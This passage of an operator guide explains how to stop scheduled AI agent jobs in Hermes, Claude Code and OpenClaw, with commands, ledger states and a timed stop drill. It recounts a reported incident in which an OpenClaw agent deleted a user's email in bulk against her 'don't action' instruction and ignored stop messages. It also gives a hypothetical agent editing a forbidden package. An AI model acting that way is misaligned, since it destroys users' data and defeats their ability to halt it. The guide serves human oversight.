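Revoking the model's key is a less dependable way to stop a job. According to Nous Research, Hermes can switch to another stored credential for the same provider, and an unpinned job can also use its fallback providers. Changing a permission inside the harness may not affect the current run, because OpenClaw promises a fresh policy check only each time a job runs.

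### Pausing and cancelling in Hermes Agent

As of 24 November, the Hermes command `hermes cron pause <job>` stopped the later runs of one job, while the similarly named `hermes pause` was an emergency stop for all scheduled work.

The emergency stop blocks new scheduled runs whether they come from Hermes's own timer, its catch-up routine or an outside scheduling service. Hermes sends an outside service an instruction to retry in 60 seconds, so the run isn't lost. Runs already in progress continue, and an operator can still start a job by hand with `hermes cron run` or the dashboard's Trigger button.

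After `hermes resume`, work that came due during the pause catches up under the usual rules for missed runs. An operator who halts everything because of one bad job should pause that job separately before lifting the emergency stop, or it could start again within about a minute.

To stop a run in progress, the operator uses `hermes cron cancel`. Hermes records the request against that particular run, and the run picks it up at its next check for cancellation. What happens next depends on the payload:

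- For a script, Hermes signals the whole process tree to exit and kills whatever remains after a grace period. This includes programs the script left running in the background.
- For a model turn, Hermes interrupts the agent at its next checkpoint. Nous Research gives no time limit for reaching one, so an agent waiting for a slow command may not stop immediately.

Cancelling a run leaves the job enabled, and its next run goes ahead as planned. Hermes sends no failure notice for a cancelled run and doesn't add it to the job's count of consecutive failures. A colleague expecting the result may therefore hear nothing, so it helps to give a reason with `--reason`, which Hermes saves in the run history.

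Deleting a job with `hermes cron remove` also cancels its current run. This is convenient for a job nobody needs, but when somebody deletes a job from outside its run, Hermes discards the run's output. If the run did something unexpected, cancelling it and pausing the job preserves more evidence.

Restarting the gateway does not reliably stop a run. When the gateway runs as a systemd service, Hermes normally gives each due job its own worker process, which survives a gateway restart. On machines without a user session for systemd, such as many containers, a restart kills the job. Stopping the gateway may not halt every schedule either, because jobs that run only a script still start if system cron calls `hermes cron tick`.

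### Escape, deletion and the off switch in Claude Code

Claude Code has controls to stop a waiting loop, a single task or the whole scheduler. According to Anthropic, as of 24 November a user could press Esc to stop a self-paced loop while it waited for its next iteration.

To cancel one scheduled task, the user asks Claude, which calls the CronDelete tool with the task's eight-character ID. Claude could choose the wrong task, so the user should check the list afterwards. Closing the terminal does not reliably cancel tasks, because most return when the user resumes the session.

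Setting the environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_CRON=1` disables the scheduler, so existing tasks stop firing and nobody can create new ones. A program receives its environment variables when it starts, so setting this one in a second terminal doesn't affect a session that is already open. The user has to restart the session with the variable set.

In a background session with Claude idle, pressing Ctrl+C twice on an empty prompt detaches the user's terminal but doesn't stop a self-paced loop, which starts its next iteration on schedule. Many people use Ctrl+C to end a program, so they could easily believe they had stopped the loop. To stop it, they need to press Esc before detaching.

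A self-paced loop can also appear to have ended when it hasn't. If an iteration finishes without either scheduling the next one or stopping the loop, Claude Code schedules one more about 20 minutes later. The loop ends only if that iteration doesn't schedule another. A user can confirm that the loop has stopped by checking the task list or waiting more than 20 minutes.

According to Anthropic, most slash commands entered while Claude Code is working wait until the current turn finishes, but a few, including `/tasks`, run immediately.

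### Why "stop requested" and "stopped" are separate states

A stop button sends a request, and the run may continue for a while or finish before the request arrives. If the harness changes the status to `cancelled` as soon as somebody clicks, the record may be wrong. The Hermes desktop app instead shows "Stopping…" and confirms that the run has stopped only once the ledger contains a `cancelled` row.

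As of 28 September, before OpenClaw removed its task ledger, the command `openclaw tasks cancel` reported success for an ordinary run only after the run had settled as cancelled. It didn't report a new success if the run was missing, had already ended or could not be confirmed as stopped.

The ledger also separated a task's stored status from what OpenClaw could observe. A task could have the status `running` while its execution was `unknown`, meaning OpenClaw couldn't tell whether the task was still working. An operator who read `unknown` as "stopped" might restart the task and end up with two copies running.

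OpenClaw's audit had a `cancel_stuck` warning for TaskFlow, the feature that coordinated several tasks. It appeared when somebody had requested cancellation more than five minutes earlier, no child tasks were active, and the flow still hadn't reached a final state. A harness can give this warning only if it stores the time of the request separately from the time of the stop.

Operators could see some sub-agents in the ledger but could not cancel them from it. When an agent running on Codex started helpers through Codex's own tools, Codex controlled their execution, and OpenClaw recorded only the activity visible to it. If an operator tried to cancel one of these helpers, OpenClaw rejected the request and left the task's status unchanged. The operator had to use Codex's tools in the parent session instead. Rejecting the request was right, because a `cancelled` label would have hidden the fact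 that the agent was still running. But in an emergency, operators need to know beforehand which sub-agents they can't cancel from the ledger, so the list should mark these as "view only" and link to the session that controls them.

Cancelling a run also didn't cancel any other run of a coding agent that OpenClaw had queued under the same request ID. A person who cancelled the first run could find the second one running later.

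OpenClaw's job controls were simpler. On 24 October, OpenClaw listed commands to disable or remove a job, but its page on managing automations listed none for cancelling a run. Setting `cron.enabled: false` or `OPENCLAW_SKIP_CRON=1` turned off all automations. Two details could catch an operator out:

- A disabled job can become active again without anyone clicking "Enable". Software that manages jobs through OpenClaw's API can turn one back on if its request includes `enabled: true`. After disabling a job created this way, the operator should also correct the configuration that defines it.
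- OpenClaw keeps deleting old run records while automations are off. A team that halts the scheduler for ten days to investigate an incident would lose its history after seven, so it should export the records first.

### The inbox deletion of February 2026

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave OpenClaw access to her real inbox after using it on a small test one. She asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent then began deleting email in bulk. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshots.

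Yue said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. Wang and colleagues modelled their inbox experiment on this case. When Yue questioned the agent afterwards, however, it replied that it remembered the instruction and had violated it, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. But she had just repeated the instruction in her question, so the reply is poor evidence of what was in the agent's context during the deletions.

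Yue tried to stop the agent by sending chat messages from her phone. She asked what was going on at 18:00, then wrote "Do not do that" at 18:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 18:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 18:03. The agent kept running commands, and she finally ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* also quotes her messages to the agent, in which she wrote that she couldn't stop it "until I killed all the processes on the host".

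OpenClaw already had a stop control that didn't depend on the model. A copy of its command list from just before the incident, *slash commands*, includes `/stop`. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that commenters told Yue the program would also have recognised a plain "stop". The harness compared each message with a list of exact phrases. Yue's messages apparently didn't match any of them, so it would have treated them as ordinary conversation.

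A setting determined how quickly an ordinary message reached the model. A copy of the documentation in openskynet, a fork of OpenClaw, lists the default as `collect`, which held new messages until the current run ended. If Yue's installation used that default, the agent would not have received her messages while it was deleting email. Another mode, `steer`, passed messages to the agent during a run, but according to OpenClaw, this doesn't abort a tool that is already running. A message delivered this way would also have stopped the deletions only if the model followed it.

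Within days, OpenClaw (2026) added more stop phrases in version 2026.2.24-beta.1, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", and allowed for punctuation at the end. By 26 October, the list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* contained all three messages that Yue had sent as orders. The phrase still has to be the whole message. "Please stop deleting my email" isn't on the list, though a frightened user might well type it. Exact matching prevents a sentence such as "Don't stop until the tests pass" from ending a run, so a clearly visible stop button is better than a longer list of phrases.

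The inbox deletion wasn't a scheduled job, as Yue had started the work herself and was watching it. But the same weakness matters for scheduled jobs, because several of their stop controls also go through a model. Hermes normally adds a footer to its scheduled messages with instructions to stop a job by sending the agent a new message, such as "stop reminder Morning feeds". In OpenClaw, the documented way to end a background process from chat is to ask the agent to kill it. These methods are convenient when everything is working, but a poor choice when the agent has stopped following instructions or is too busy to read them.

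A scheduled job often runs in its own session, so a "stop" typed into the user's usual chat may end whatever is running there and leave the job running. The stop control should therefore act on a run ID and send its request directly to the harness.

Killing the process worked for Yue, but in newer versions the stop may not last. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026), eligible interrupted tasks resume after a restart. Anyone who kills the Gateway in an emergency should restart it with `OPENCLAW_SKIP_CRON=1`, disable the job, and check that the interrupted run hasn't resumed. The variable is documented as turning off automations and may not cover work that was already under way.

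### Stopping the dependency check at 02:04

Suppose the developer is working late on Wednesday 13 January and notices at 02:04 that the nightly check is editing `payments-core`, which its prompt forbids. The check runs in Hermes and has not yet opened a pull request. The developer starts with these commands:

```sh
hermes cron cancel job-3f9a12 --reason "editing payments-core"
hermes cron pause job-3f9a12
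hermes cron runs job-3f9a12 --limit 5
```

The developer should cancel the current run before pausing the job, because the damage is happening now and the next run isn't due for almost 24 hours. For a job that runs every minute, the developer should pause first, or a new run could start just after the old one stops. The emergency stop, `hermes pause`, would be the wrong command here because it would leave the check running. It would also hold back the 01:30 backup if nobody lifted it before the following night.

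The third command shows whether the run has stopped. In the invented ledger format from earlier, a successful stop would look like this:

```json
{"run":"run-5530","event":"stop_requested","at":"2027-01-13T02:04:20+01:00","by":"developer@example.com","reason":"editing payments-core"}
{"run":"run-5530","event":"cancelled","at":"2027-01-13T02:05:02+01:00"}
```

The agent could have pushed a branch in the 42 seconds between the two lines. If the second line has not appeared after a minute, the developer should revoke the GitHub token for `storefront-bot`. If the agent seems about to open the pull request, it is better to revoke the token immediately, even though the developer will then have to replace it. The agent can still edit files on the server without the token, so if the run continues, the developer also has to kill the run's worker process there.

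If the ledger shows `completed`, the cancellation arrived too late and changed nothing. The developer then has a finished run to clean up after.

After the run ends, the developer should check for any processes it left running. Nous Research describes ending the whole process tree for scripts, but for an agent it describes only interrupting the turn. A test server that the agent started at 02:03 might therefore still be running. If so, the developer can find it in the process list and stop it by hand.

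The developer then lists the run's effects by checking GitHub for branches and pull requests from `storefront-bot` since 02:00, and `/srv/storefront` for changed files. Before undoing anything, they save the run's transcript and a copy of the changes, since these may show why the agent ignored the exclusion. If the backup succeeded, it finished by 01:50 and contains the repository as it was before the check started.

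The developer shouldn't resume the job until something other than the prompt protects `payments-core`, such as a rule that rejects pull requests changing that package. They should also replace the token and finish the repairs first, because a run can start soon after they resume the job. If they resume it on Wednesday afternoon, its next run is at 02:00 on Thursday. If they wait until 09:00 on Thursday, the job will have missed its 02:00 run, and by default Hermes will start a catch-up run at its next check of the schedule.

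### A timed stop drill

A team can find out how long these steps take by practising on a harmless job. The script below writes the time to two files every second for 90 seconds, once from the main process and once from a child process:

```sh
#!/usr/bin/env bash
# ~/.hermes/scripts/stop-drill.sh
beat() { for i in $(seq 90); do date +%T >> "/tmp/drill-$1"; sleep 1; done; }
beat child &
beat parent
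wait
```

This command schedules it every three minutes in Hermes:

```sh
hermes cron create "every 3m" --no-agent --script stop-drill.sh \
  --deliver local --name "stop drill"
```

The last timestamp in each file shows when that process stopped, even if the ledger records something different. If the stop fails, the script ends by itself after 90 seconds. For the tests that need a model, the team can add a second job that prompts an agent to run a slow command and then create a branch in an empty test repository. The agent uses an account that exists only for the drill.

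Someone who might be on call at night and didn't set up the jobs should do the drill. They should start from a phone, since that is where Yue's attempt failed. The time limits below are suggested starting points for the office server, and the vendors don't promise to meet them.

| Test | The team passes if |
|---|---|
| Find the script job and pause it during a run | The person does this within 2 minutes without asking the agent. The current run finishes, and no other run starts in the next 7 minutes |
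| Resume the job and cancel the run that follows | Both files stop growing within 15 seconds, and the ledger shows `cancelled` |
| Cancel the agent during its slow command | The ledger shows `cancelled` within 2 minutes, the slow command has ended, and no branch appears |
| Halt the scheduler for 7 minutes, then resume it | No scheduled run starts during the halt, and each job starts only one catch-up run afterwards |
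| Revoke the drill account's token during an agent run | The agent's next attempt to use the repository fails, and it doesn't succeed with another account |
| Restart the server after cancelling a run | The cancelled run doesn't start again |

OpenClaw's audit waited five minutes before warning about a stuck cancellation. That would be too long for an agent that is deleting email, since Yue made all her attempts to stop hers by message within three minutes.

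For each cancellation, the team should record how long someone took to request the stop after noticing the problem, and how long confirmation took after the request. If the request took too long, people need a clearer job list or easier access to the stop button. If confirmation took too long, the cause is in the harness or the job. The team could split a slow command into shorter ones so that the agent reaches a checkpoint sooner, or revoke credentials first when stopping that kind of job.

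A harder version of the script starts the child process with `setsid`, which moves it out of the script's process group, so a stop signal sent to the group won't reach it. Some ordinary server programs detach themselves in a similar way. If the child's file keeps growing after the ledger shows `cancelled`, the team needs to check the process list after every real cancellation.

The drill is worth repeating after each harness upgrade, because a release can change what a stop command does. After each drill, the team should delete the drill jobs, revoke their token and confirm that both are gone.
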